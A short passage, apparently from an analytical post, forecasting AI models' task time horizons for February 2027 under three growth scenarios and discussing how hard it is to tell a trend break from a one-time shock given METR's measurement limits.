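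The miss could be a break, a permanent shock or a temporary deviation, and each implies a different horizon for February 2027. If growth has sped up for good and repeats the past year's pace, the horizon will reach 144 hours. If a large shock raised the level but growth returns to one doubling every seven months, it will reach 39 hours. If progress falls back to the old trend line, it will be about 11 hours, slightly below the estimate for Opus 4.6.

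One more year of data may not be enough to tell a break from a shock. With the yearly scatter of the worked series, an analyst who knew both growth rates exactly and assigned the next year to the closer one would be wrong about 17% of the time. With two more years of data, the error rate would be 9%. Both 39 and 144 hours are also above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable estimates. To tell them apart, the analyst would need a suite with much longer tasks and would have to re-measure the older models on it before comparing growth rates.
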